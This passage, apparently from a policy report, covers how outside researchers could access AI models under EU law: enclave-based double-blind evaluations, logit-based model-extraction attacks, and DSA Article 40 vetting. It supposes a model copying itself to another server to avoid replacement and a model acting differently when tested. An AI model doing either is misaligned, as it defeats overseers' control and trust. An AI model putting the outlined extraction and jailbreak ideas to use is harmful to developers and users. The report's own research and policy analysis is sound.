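The enclave's hardware encrypts its memory, so not even the computer's owner can read it. When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. The enclave signs the hashes with a secret key derived from numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer and the researcher each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the researcher sends in her encrypted questions. The enclave runs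 the test, releases the result and shuts down.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of an enclave with both a company's proprietary model and another organisation's secret test. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on harmful content in the Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

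The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. The party that launches the enclave pays for it and can switch it off, but has no other privileges. If the regulator launched it, the developer could not end an unwelcome test. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant of $10.9 million over two years to develop the system. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the main obstacle now is the time people must spend on legal agreements and code review.

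The pilot's guarantees depended partly on trusting Google. An enclave protects its users only if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company do not conspire against them. Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and its services also signed and verified the record of what software was running. Some of Google's proprietary code could not be replaced with open-source parts in time, and AVERI agreed to the test even though it could not have all of that code inspected. These compromises were reasonable between partners, but a researcher who suspected the developer of cheating would want a cloud company and a verifier that were independent of it.

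The pilot ran on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The illustrative model would need at least 25 of these chips just to hold its weights, and enclaves that spread one model over many chips are still future work. Researchers also have to finalize their code in advance, which rules out much exploratory work. For now, enclaves are best suited to fixed tests of smaller models where the developer must not see the questions.

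### Supervised visits and copies of the weights

Researchers can also access a model on site. OpenMined describes a similar arrangement at the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. Researchers with special sworn status enter the building without electronic devices, analyse sensitive data on a secure computer and submit their code. After they leave, an employee reviews and runs the code and sends them the results. Nuclear inspectors also work on site, and Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries.

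If a researcher visited a developer, the company would supply computing power, a room and a supervisor, and the researcher's institution would probably pay for travel. Visits suit confidential documents and training methods because the researcher can read and ask about them without taking a copy. They work poorly for studies that run for months, large teams and people who cannot travel. Visitors will also remember some of what they read, so the developer has to rely partly on confidentiality rules.

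Transferring a copy of the weights gives researchers the most freedom to experiment, but it does not give them the product's web search, filters or users. They also have to obtain hardware to run the model. Four servers with eight H100 chips each would hold the illustrative model with some memory to spare. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $96 an hour, or about $70,000 for a month of continuous use. On a shared server, an experiment might need the model for only a fraction of a second.

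### How strong are the security concerns?

**Theft of weights.** In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers it had vetted, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, a careless researcher can lose only her access key, which the developer can cancel. The attackers who stole METR's key, for instance, did not get the models. Each new connection still gives attackers another possible way in.

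**Reconstruction from outputs.** In its last step, a language model computes the token scores by multiplying a list of *d* numbers, *h*, by a matrix *W*:

scores = W·h.

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only *d* independent directions. Someone who collects more than *d* complete lists can count those directions to find the model's internal width. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this method to estimate a width of about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole final matrix of two smaller OpenAI models, up to symmetries, for less than $20.

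These attacks worked but yielded only a small part of each model. In the illustrative model, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix would contain 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total. The attacks can also take many requests, because APIs return only the few most likely tokens and an attacker has to artificially raise the scores of chosen tokens to collect the list bit by bit. One of Finlayson and colleagues' methods needs about 25,000 requests per complete list, or about 100 million for 4,096 lists. The study of polling hours in German and Turkish needed 7,600 requests. A limit on the number of requests would stop this attack without affecting the study.

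Output probabilities can also reveal information about a confidential input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the scores of the 20 most likely tokens were enough to guess, better than chance, details of an input that the question had not asked about. This could matter if the input contained private messages or the developer's standing instructions.

A competitor could train its own model on the answers. That risk is a reason to limit how many answers researchers can obtain, but not to refuse access, since developers already sell answers to the public.

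**Misuse of altered versions.** The evidence for this risk is strong. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. If the altered version stays on the developer's servers, the developer can log its use and delete it when the project ends. Dangerous answers could still leave the servers, but many studies do not need them to be released. For instance, in a test of whether a model can break into a computer system, the server could run the attack in isolation and return only whether it succeeded.

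The risk that outside researchers will leak a developer's methods is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. In the 2024 enclave trial, the outside researcher could see the model's full design, which was harmless only because GPT-2 was already public. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's employees may pass more know-how to competitors than auditors would, since companies regularly recruit from one another. That weakens the objection, but companies have more influence over their own staff, and Casper and colleagues doubt that a company could make outsiders follow its safeguards as closely without legal backing.

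### When a refusal is reasonable

The table matches each risk to the means of access that reduces it most.

| Risk | Suitable means of access | When refusal is still reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Interface, or code beside the model with a cap on output | The researcher wants her own copy of a highly capable closed model |
| Reconstruction | Volume limits, with probes and statistics computed on the server | She wants unlimited raw values from both sides of the same layers |
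| Misuse of altered versions | Logged sessions, scoring on the server and deletion afterwards | The study needs to release answers that could help someone cause mass harm |
| Leaked methods | Supervised visit for documents, enclave for confidential code | The secret has little bearing on the research question |

A coordinator would also have to ask what access the developer already allows. If the developer sells fine-tuning to the general public, it would have little basis for calling the same service too dangerous for a vetted researcher. If it lets invited evaluators read a model's written-out reasoning, it should have to explain why a university team with equal safeguards cannot. The developer could reply that the risk grows with the number of people who have access. That would justify a queue or a limit on simultaneous projects, but not a general refusal.

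The alternative must also let the researcher answer her question. Suppose a computer scientist asks for a model's weights to test whether activations can reveal lies. An offer to run her code beside the model and return compressed activations would probably be enough. An ordinary chat account would not be, and neither would the developer's summary of its own lie-detection research, since she could not check it. OpenMined similarly says that a secure environment for platform data fails if it contains the wrong data, lacks documentation or bars the tools researchers need.

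Cost can justify a refusal, but only for large requests. Recording activations for a hundred conversations costs a developer next to nothing, whereas retraining a large model without one part of its training data could cost millions. The developer could pay for computing up to a fixed amount per project, with research funders paying the rest. A public cluster like NDIF's would suit open models. Moving closed weights there would bring back the risk of theft, so for closed models public money would be better spent reimbursing the developer for time on its own hardware.

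### Checking that researchers get the public model

The regulator can check whether researchers are getting the version that the public uses by comparing the two from outside. Its staff open ordinary accounts and put the same questions to the public service many times, using the same settings and switching off web search where possible. They then look up the probability that the research version assigns to each answer.

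Suppose the public service answers "7" in 240 of 1,000 attempts. If the research version is the same, it should give "7" a probability between about 21% and 27%. A probability of 35% would mean that something is different, though it could be the standing instructions rather than the model. The regulator should use many questions, including politically sensitive ones, and spread them over accounts that the developer cannot easily recognise.

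If the public API returns probabilities, the regulator can also use the mathematics behind the reconstruction attack to check whether the public and research versions differ. Once it has *d* independent lists of scores from the research version, it can express any other list from the same final matrix as a combination of them. If a list from the public service can't be expressed this way, it must come from a different matrix. Finlayson and colleagues used this property as a signature to match outputs, with high accuracy, to the open models that produced them. But a developer could alter the earlier layers and leave the final matrix unchanged, so a matching signature does not prove that the models are identical.

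A hash of the weights would be more precise. Each time the developer released a model, it would deposit a hash of the weights file with the regulator, who could later compare it with the hash of the researchers' version. An enclave could calculate and sign the hash if its software included that step. In the pilot with Gemini, the weights entered the enclave separately from the software that the signed record covered.

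Matching hashes prove only that researchers have the file the developer declared. To confirm that the public service runs the same file, the regulator would need to inspect some of its servers, preferably without warning. The regulator would also need to know about every version in use, since a developer may run compressed copies of a model on different chips, send easy questions to a smaller model or test a new version on some users. The developer should therefore keep a dated log of its models, filters and standing instructions, with the share of traffic each version handled.

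A version with fewer safeguards will fail these comparisons by design. The developer should identify the corresponding public version and record every difference between the two. The regulator could then test both on ordinary questions, where the safeguards should not affect the answers, and ask the developer to explain any differences.

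## Who could apply, for what research, and who would decide

Even with secure access, an authority still has to decide which researchers to admit. Article 40(8) sets seven conditions, which lawmakers wrote for studies of online platforms. If applied unchanged to AI models, these conditions would exclude some of the people who know most about testing models and admit a few whom drafters might want to exclude.

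One of the first decisions under Article 40(4) shows how demanding the conditions are. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 they learned that the Irish coordinator had rejected the application on five of seven points. Among other things, it found that they had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were in a language it does not accept.

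### Affiliation and independence

Under condition (a), a research organisation's main goal must be scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must also either work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) adds that civil society organisations can qualify if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission.

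The table applies conditions (a) and (b) to seven applicants who might want access to an OpenAI model. The ratings are based on the wording of the law because there are hardly any decisions to rely on.

| Applicant | Affiliation (a) | Independence from commercial interests (b) |
|---|---|---|
| University team with a public grant | Pass | Pass |
| Evaluation non-profit with free credits from a rival developer | Probably pass | Unclear |
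| Professor who works one day a week for Google | Pass | Fail |
| Doctoral student on a grant from OpenAI | Pass | Doubtful |
| Commercial auditing firm | Fail, unless it reinvests all its profits in research | Probably fail |
| Tester without an institution | Fail | Pass |
| University laboratory with money from a foreign army | Pass | Pass |

Evaluation non-profits are more likely to fail the independence requirement than the affiliation requirement. METR, for instance, used free tokens from Anthropic and has worked with several of Anthropic's competitors. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* noted that, under the draft rules, coordinators would have to work out for themselves what "independent from commercial interests" means. The final rules consider only interests relevant to the project, but this helps less in AI than elsewhere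 because the large developers all compete with one another. Credits from Google could therefore be relevant to a study of OpenAI.

A strict reading would also exclude many academics. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, point out that AI research in industry has outgrown public research in money and infrastructure. Academics who want to work with large models often depend on a company for grants, computing power or a second job. Condition (c) requires applicants to disclose their funding, which suggests that company money does not automatically disqualify them. A clause for AI models could therefore exclude anyone with a salary, shares or a consulting contract from a developer, and require other applicants only to disclose grants and computing credits. It should also state that computing power a developer supplies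 under the clause does not count as a commercial interest.

There are good reasons to keep the condition in some form. Pierri and colleagues describe a collaboration between Meta and about two dozen prominent researchers. An independent analysis found that the collaboration's results made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because the results did not reveal temporary changes to the algorithm around the 2020 US election. But this case supports independent access more than checking researchers' finances, since Meta controlled what the researchers could study.

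The last row of the table shows a gap in Article 40(8), which requires independence from commercial interests but not from governments. A coordinator would learn about the army's money from the funding statement but would have no clear ground for refusing the laboratory because of it. That is tolerable for data on video recommendations, but less so for a model without safeguards that can find weaknesses in computer networks. Excluding everyone with military funding would go too far, because many respectable universities accept defence grants. The authority could instead ask whether a military or intelligence service pays for this particular project or can see its results before publication.

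Some people who find ways around a model's safeguards do so in their spare time and have no affiliation with a research organisation. Condition (a) excludes them, but a university could help them meet it by giving them a visiting fellowship. Under the delegated regulation, the European Commission accepts "any other form of legal association" with a research organisation as an alternative to an employment contract.

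A drafter could also require affiliation only for deeper access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the Commission, in its decision against X, found that platforms may not reject applicants for *public* data solely because they have no affiliation. Under the same distinction for AI models, an unaffiliated tester could send automated questions to the public chatbot, while fine-tuning or access to a version without safeguards would require an institution that can answer for the researcher.

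### Security, necessity and a fixed plan

Goanta and Iamnitchi's data security plan followed standards that had satisfied the funders of their earlier grants, but the coordinator found it insufficient. Applicants can support their plans with a commitment letter from their institution and, for personal data, a privacy risk assessment. Bruns adds that applicants have to meet the international security standards ISO 27001 and 27002. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an Article 40 request is really an application by a university "with a researcher's face". It needs the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and contracts between the institutions if more than one takes part.

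Much of this would be unnecessary for an experiment on a model that stays on the developer's servers and processes only invented questions. But condition (d) would not cover dangerous results that contain no personal data and reveal no trade secret, such as a list of 50 prompts that reliably make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The researcher should not keep such a list on an ordinary laptop. An applicant who expects dangerous results should have to explain how she will store them and who will see them.

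Under condition (e), necessity and proportionality, if data is available from another source, the coordinator has to check that the researcher has a good reason for requesting it from the company. A developer could therefore point a computer scientist who studies lie detection to an open-weight model. If she wants to know whether her method works on the model behind ChatGPT, she can reply that the delegated regulation accepts that data from other sources may be unsuitable.

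Daphne Keller writes in Verfassungsblog that this condition is the right place to balance research against competing interests, because it allows a different answer for each project. She gives the example of researchers who collect posts from a group for cancer patients but discard the names. An AI researcher could similarly have the server discard harmful answers after scoring them.

Condition (f) limits researchers to the work they planned, but experiments on models can easily lead elsewhere. A team studying whether a chatbot flatters its users might discover that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and want to pursue that instead. If every change needed a new application, the team could wait another 80 working days. A clause could let researchers change their research question after notifying the authority, provided they use the same operations on the same model.

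### Publishing results that could cause harm

Condition (g), the promise to publish, has no exception for results that could help someone commit a crime. Suppose a vetted researcher finds a short text that disables the safeguards of four companies' models when anyone adds it to a request. Publishing the text would let criminals use it the same day, but keeping the finding to herself would break her promise and leave the models' users unaware that the safeguards are weak.

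In most cases a researcher could publish that an attack exists, how often it works and which defences fail, and send the text of the attack only to the developers and the authority. That would be a sensible reading of "research results". This approach does not work when the idea itself is dangerous, such as a training trick that any programmer could repeat after reading one sentence about it.

For those cases, the clause would need to include a power to delay or restrict publication. The authority should hold that power, because a developer might call a result dangerous when it is only embarrassing. The Code of Practice's usual limit of 30 business days could serve as a model, with extensions only while the danger persists.

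Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review and publication. They note that outsiders cannot reproduce a study if only the original team may see the data, and that academics depend on publications for their careers. Their own application failed partly because they had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the need to protect data. Models offer a better solution than platform data does, because a second vetted team could read a confidential annex, run the same experiment on the same version of the model and state publicly whether it got the same result.

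### Should researchers have to prove their skill?

Article 40(8) does not require applicants to show expertise in their subject. A historian with an employment contract can qualify for data from TikTok, and the European Commission has expressly welcomed research from many disciplines and with many methods. There is no reason to change this for a study of polling hours. But expertise matters when testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, because someone without training in biology may overlook a dangerous answer or mistake nonsense for one.

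The AI Office has begun to define such qualifications for the independent external evaluators whom developers use under the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the AI Office held on 15 July 2026 with experts from 19 organisations. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field in question, such as biology or computer security, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

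This independence test concerns only the evaluator's relationship with the developer being studied, whereas Article 40 covers commercial interests in general. A firm that earns its income from testing models for banks might satisfy the AI Office in a study of OpenAI but would have difficulty under Article 40. The narrower test has some merit for AI research because it addresses the developer's influence, which could distort the result, without excluding everyone who earns money from testing. But it may not cover an evaluator who works for a competitor, so a drafter would need to add that case.

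Scores would also let the authority match the level of access to the applicant's skill. It could require little from applicants who want to send automated prompts, and a record of relevant work from those who want a version of the model without safeguards. However, established organisations could keep their advantage, since newcomers cannot build a record without access. Pierri and colleagues describe a similar circle in platform research, where researchers need data to win a grant and a grant to pay for the work of obtaining data. Applying jointly with an experienced team would be one way for newcomers to start building a record.

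The scoring system is unfinished, and the AI Office warns that its views may change. Workshop participants asked for clarifications and commented on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office had chosen them because they had experience evaluating models or had published on the subject, so some were advising on rules that may affect their own business. According to the European Commission's call for participants, the workshop would not cover the requirements for scientific panel members or for experts the Commission appoints itself. A drafter could borrow the scoring method, but vetted researchers would need their own standard.

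### Research on which risks?

A project also has to serve the purpose in Article 40(4). If access were extended to AI models, what many researchers could study would depend on whether that purpose referred to the DSA's systemic risks or the AI Act's.

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a companion chatbot with 50 million EU users encourages teenagers to skip meals. The chatbot runs on a small model of modest ability. If the Commission has designated the service, her project passes the DSA's test, because Article 34 lists the protection of minors and serious harm to physical and mental well-being, but it fails the AI Act's test, because the risk does not come from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models.

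Suppose a computer scientist wants to know whether a very capable model, which its developer sells only to software companies, would copy itself to another server if it learned that the developer planned to replace it. Her research would qualify under the AI Act because it concerns loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must assess. It would not qualify under the DSA, even if she called the danger a threat to public security, because Article 34 covers that threat only when it stems from the design, functioning or use of a designated service, and the model is not part of one.

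The Commission has read the DSA's purpose clause broadly. X had rejected research as not "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who collects posts about elections in several countries, only some of them in the EU. In the Commission's view, such a project qualifies if the wider comparison helps researchers understand the risks in the EU. The word "solely" in Article 40(12) limits what researchers do with the data and does not require every post to concern the EU.

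By the same reasoning, basic research on how models store facts could qualify if it helps explain why they mislead voters. A researcher could also ask for access to a smaller model as a comparison, even though that model poses no systemic risk. Marsh and Seiling note that it remains unclear how strictly the results must be limited to the permitted purpose. That question will come up often in AI research, because a tool that detects lies in one chatbot may also be worth money to other developers.

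Even a generous reading of one list of risks cannot cover the other, but a clause that accepted research on either list would admit both projects. The authority would then receive more applications and need to understand eating disorders as well as autonomous software. These demands are a reason to give it outside advisers rather than to make half the field ineligible.

### Article 40's record so far

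In 2024 Halil and colleagues sent a request for data on illegal content to the national authority in each of the 27 member states. Six requests concerned platforms established in different countries, such as Zalando in Germany, and 21 concerned Wikipedia, which then appeared to have no establishment in the EU. Twenty-five authorities replied, after 18.7 days on average, and none provided data. The authorities in Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden said they would process the request but later decided not to. Slovenia's authority said national law did not allow it to process a request written in English.

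The study shows how differently 27 authorities can treat nearly identical letters. It does not show how the present system works, because the detailed rules did not exist at the time, and many of the authorities cited this to explain their responses. The Commission had planned to adopt those rules in early 2024 but did so more than a year later. In May 2025 it took five member states to court for failing to appoint a coordinator or give it the necessary powers.

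Pierri and colleagues report from an 18-month pilot, supported by the European Research Council, that brought together researchers, coordinators and the Commission. They expected the first requests to go slowly because researchers think about methods and academic freedom while officials worry about liability. They also noted that platforms have much larger legal departments than universities. Their recommendations include sorting datasets by sensitivity and offering standard contracts through the portal. The coordinator rejected an application from Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot hosted by the Research Council.

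By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, including some on AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reported on 16 September that the coordinators had approved none. By then the limit of 80 working days, counted from submission, had passed for all 49, though coordinators may have extended it. Some of the delay is probably because the procedure is new. Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that they applied before the Irish and Dutch guidance came out, and warn that poorly prepared applications delay everyone else's.

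Researchers have not fared much better with public data, which they request directly from the platforms. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers for *Post-Post-API Age*. Many had not applied because they did not know they could. Most of those who had applied had been rejected or had received no answer.

The only fine so far concerns this public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for deceptive blue checkmarks, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access. The obstacles to access accounted for €40 million. X had no defined process for assessing applications in the first five months, later had three part-time employees working on them, and in May 2024 accepted 4.7% of applications. Marsh and Seiling report that its research access was equivalent to a service anyone could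 buy for $5,000 a month.

Enforcement was slow even in this clear case. The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024 and accepted X's plan for improvement two years later. The Board for Digital Services, in which the national coordinators sit, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the proposed audit. X has six months to carry it out, until January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). An AI developer could release several models in the two and a half years between the preliminary findings and that deadline.

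Researchers who are granted access may still not receive useful data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, compared what Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts with what the companies' research interfaces returned. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts the accounts had seen. TikTok's interface supplied 32 of the 186 data fields its website sends to a browser, and many of the missing fields concerned moderation. An authority for AI research would therefore have to check what data developers provide as well as which researchers they admit.

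### Four possible decision-makers

**National coordinators** already have a portal, a procedure and legal powers, and their knowledge of the DSA's risks would help with requests for conversation records. But a clause that copied Article 40 would add OpenAI's models to the Irish coordinator's already heavy workload. Irish administrative law would also govern the decisions, as it did for Goanta and Iamnitchi, although they had applied in the Netherlands. According to Mondaq, a platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, outside Article 40's timetable for objections.

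Coordinators also cannot punish a company that ignores them on vetted access, since the Commission is responsible for enforcement. It is unclear whether researchers could take the company to court themselves, because, as Peers notes, EU case law has not settled whether individuals can sue a large platform for breaching the DSA.

The AI Office could decide on access and supervise compliance itself. It knows the models, and it could check a developer's claim that an experiment is impossible against the developer's documentation. Having a single office decide would also prevent 27 different interpretations of the rules. However, the AI Office has few staff and would be choosing researchers who might expose its own mistakes. As part of the Commission, it is also less independent of politics than the national Digital Services Coordinators are.

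**The scientific panel** has the expertise that coordinators lack. Its members could judge whether a study needs activations or free queries would be enough. They are a poor choice to make the final decision, because many of them might want access themselves or compete with the applicants for grants. The panel might still be useful for technical opinions if members with a conflict of interest recused themselves.

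**An independent advisory body** could review applications without these other duties. Article 40(13) already allows for independent advisory mechanisms. Coordinators may consult only experts with no ties to the applicant or the company, and they must record each consultation. A standing body would give more consistent advice than experts each authority finds for itself. But it would need funding, and its opinions would add weeks to the procedure unless the law set a deadline.

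Which authority should decide probably depends on what the researcher requests. Digital Services Coordinators are better placed to judge access to records of how people use a service, and the AI Office to judge experiments on a model. The same advisory body could help both. A project that needs both kinds of access should not need two separate approvals, so one authority would have to take the lead.

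Comparative research also needs a rule that lets one application cover several companies. Bruns notes that under Article 40, researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each. Under the same system, a researcher testing whether a safety method fails in the same way at four AI companies would need four approvals, and a single refusal could ruin the comparison. If the AI Office decided on access to models, she could submit one application for all four.

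### Foreign researchers and US export controls

Article 40 is open to researchers anywhere in the world, and as the Weizenbaum Institute notes, only the purpose of the research must relate to the EU. When X rejected applicants from outside the EU, citing data protection, the Commission replied that X was responsible for ensuring that data transfers complied with EU privacy law.

Transfers of AI technology are also subject to export controls, which the developer cannot satisfy on its own. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used these controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so the measure evidently affected people who only had remote access. A vetted researcher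 halfway through a study would probably have lost access for 19 days, even though the EU had approved her project.

Export controls can also depend on a researcher's nationality. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. An American developer may therefore have to treat sharing such technology with an Iranian doctoral student in Munich as an export to Iran, even though she counts as a researcher at a German university under Article 40. The conflict would be most serious for model weights and confidential training methods, and least serious for answers from a public chatbot.

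A possible threat to the EU's security interests can delay a decision, but Article 40(8) does not make it a separate ground for refusal. A clause on AI models would need that ground, at least for versions without safeguards. Refusal for this reason should require evidence about the particular project, because a ban by nationality would exclude many scientists at European universities and do little against a hostile government that can recruit an EU citizen.

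If giving access would conflict with US law, the clause could require the developer to apply for any export licence it needs and to offer other access in the meantime. For example, the developer might run the researcher's code itself and release only statistics, if US law allows that. If the US government refused the licence, the EU would have to choose between fining a company for obeying its own government and accepting that the US can veto researchers approved by a European authority.

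## Proposals for a researcher-access clause and the legal routes to one

Researchers have argued since at least 2022 that developers should not be the only ones to decide who studies their models. Some have proposed a voluntary review board and others a legal right of access. The EU could create such a right through several laws, which differ in who has to agree, how long the process takes and what researchers could then do with a model.

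### What researchers have proposed

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, suggested a review board for foundation models. A developer would publish a call describing the models on offer and the research it considers most urgent. Researchers would answer with a two- to three-page proposal stating their goals, the access and computing power they need, and the harm their research might cause. At least three board members, including the developer, would review each proposal for scientific merit, importance and ethical safeguards. The board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer would make the final decision.

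Access could take almost any form. The developer might run a test on the researcher's behalf, open an API, or provide weights, code, training data or computing credits. Applicants who submitted related proposals to more than one developer would link them so that reviewers could coordinate. This would make it easier to run the same test at several companies, which is difficult under Article 40.

The weakness is that the developer can ignore the board. Liang and colleagues reply that it would have to do so publicly, and that the discussion might change its mind. This would only work on a developer that cares what researchers think of it. Midjourney, which closed researchers' accounts, would probably not have given in to a critical recommendation. The developer also writes the call, so it could leave out models or subjects it would rather keep private.

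Harrington and Vermeulen found in a 2024 survey that developers controlled nearly all access, and they propose that an independent body decide instead. It would vet researchers, distribute cheap API access, and authorise access to models, data and documents through a research interface, a test environment or a query system. It could also select the people who test models before release. A public body or an industry-funded organisation could run this as a voluntary scheme. But because developers had been reluctant to work with the UK's AI Safety Institute, lawmakers might have to require access for both public institutes and approved outside researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen cite Article 40(4) as a model because it leaves companies little freedom to refuse.

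The proposal would also allow ongoing access for monitoring, whereas Article 40 access is approved one project at a time, with a start and an end date. Ongoing access would suit AI models well, because a team that tests each new version of a chatbot for election errors might otherwise need a new approval every few months. Much of the design is left to a consultation, including the levels of access and the rules on confidentiality and publication, so the proposal is still some way from a legal text.

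*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls for an amendment to the AI Act. At a minimum, any researcher should be able to query an AI system and study its answers without accreditation, and vetted researchers should get more access. The paper also proposes that NGOs and investigative journalists count as vetted researchers, and that people whose tests breach a company's terms of service get legal protection. It acknowledges that a compulsory API open to unvetted researchers might let people use the product for free.

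Hartmann and colleagues are mainly concerned with "high-risk" systems, the AI Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. A general-purpose model is not a high-risk system in itself, so a clause limited to such systems would not cover a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling hours. They also hoped the Commission would use a delegated act to let NGOs and journalists qualify as vetted researchers under the DSA. But Article 40(8) requires affiliation with a research organisation, and the Commission cannot remove that condition through a delegated act.

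Pierri and colleagues argue that large language models such as ChatGPT "meet all the criteria of the DSA" because they are intermediary services with millions of EU users and can cause systemic risks, for instance by influencing elections. They called on the EU to urgently close this gap in the DSA's coverage, which the designation of ChatGPT's search has since partly done. But they treat the model and the service as the same thing, so their proposal works for popular chatbots but not for models in general.

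| Proposal | What researchers would get | Who could apply | Who would decide | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Whatever the developer offers, up to weights and training data | Outside researchers who answer a call | The developer, on a board's advice | No |
| Harrington and Vermeulen | Models, data and documents through a controlled interface | Researchers who pass independent vetting | An independent body or a regulator | If lawmakers require it |
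| Hartmann and colleagues | Queries for all researchers, deeper access for vetted ones | Researchers, NGOs and journalists | Left open | Yes |
| Pierri and colleagues | The data that Article 40 covers | Vetted researchers under the DSA | Digital Services Coordinators | Yes |

Harrington and Vermeulen's proposal comes closest to an extension of Article 40 because it combines access to models with an independent decision and, if necessary, a legal duty. They do not choose which law should contain it.

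### Which law could contain the clause?

The table compares five routes. The times are estimates from how long similar measures took.

| Route | Legal basis | Who must agree | Likely time | What it could not deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DSA designations | Article 33 of the DSA | The Commission | About a year per service | Experiments on models; models outside very large services |
| Revised Code of Practice | Article 56 of the AI Act | The AI Office and each developer that signs | About a year | An enforceable right for researchers; access to non-signatories' models |
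| Secondary rules under the AI Act | Powers the Act already gives the Commission | The Commission, with a say for member states or Parliament | Four months or more | Any new right for researchers |
| Amendment to the AI Act | Article 114 of the EU's treaty on its functioning | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months to over three years, plus secondary rules | Access that US export law forbids |
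| Separate law | Usually also Article 114 | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Two to over three years, plus secondary rules | Access that US export law forbids |

The Commission can designate another chatbot once it has enough users, without a vote in Parliament or the Council. In October 2025, OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had 120.4 million monthly search users in the EU (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*). That was far above the threshold, but the Commission took ten months to designate the service, and the additional duties start more than fourteen months after the declaration. The next designation may be faster because the Commission has now decided that a chatbot can be a search engine.

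Designation exposes a company to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, twice the AI Act's percentage for general-purpose models, according to the Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI was preparing to comply. Designation also makes some data available to researchers without vetting. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe and will have to publish an archive of the ads. They think the Commission might also name OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, but this would do little for researchers because that law's data-sharing duties mainly serve competitors and business customers.

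Parliament and the Council could also amend the DSA itself. Article 91, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, required the Commission to report by November 2025 on how the rules for very large services apply and which providers they cover. A wider review is due by 17 November 2027, according to EU Monitor. But the DSA regulates intermediary services, and a company that only develops a model and sells it to other businesses is hard to describe as a provider of one. Lawmakers would have to widen the DSA's scope considerably to cover such a company.

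**A revised Code of Practice.** Article 56 of the AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice and having them adapted when necessary. Experts began drafting the present Code in autumn 2024 and finished it in July 2025, so a revision limited to the provisions on outside evaluators could probably be ready within a year. It could extend the promised access to activations and fine-tuning, let the AI Office choose the evaluators, and give rejected applicants a way to appeal. Some of the wording may already be available from the AI Office's January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations.

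However, the Code commits only the developers who sign it. A stricter version could lose signatories, and Meta rejected even the present one. The Code also explains how to comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, so it is a poor place for a right to study risks that those articles do not cover. Still, the Code is the quickest way to try out access to experiments before making it compulsory.

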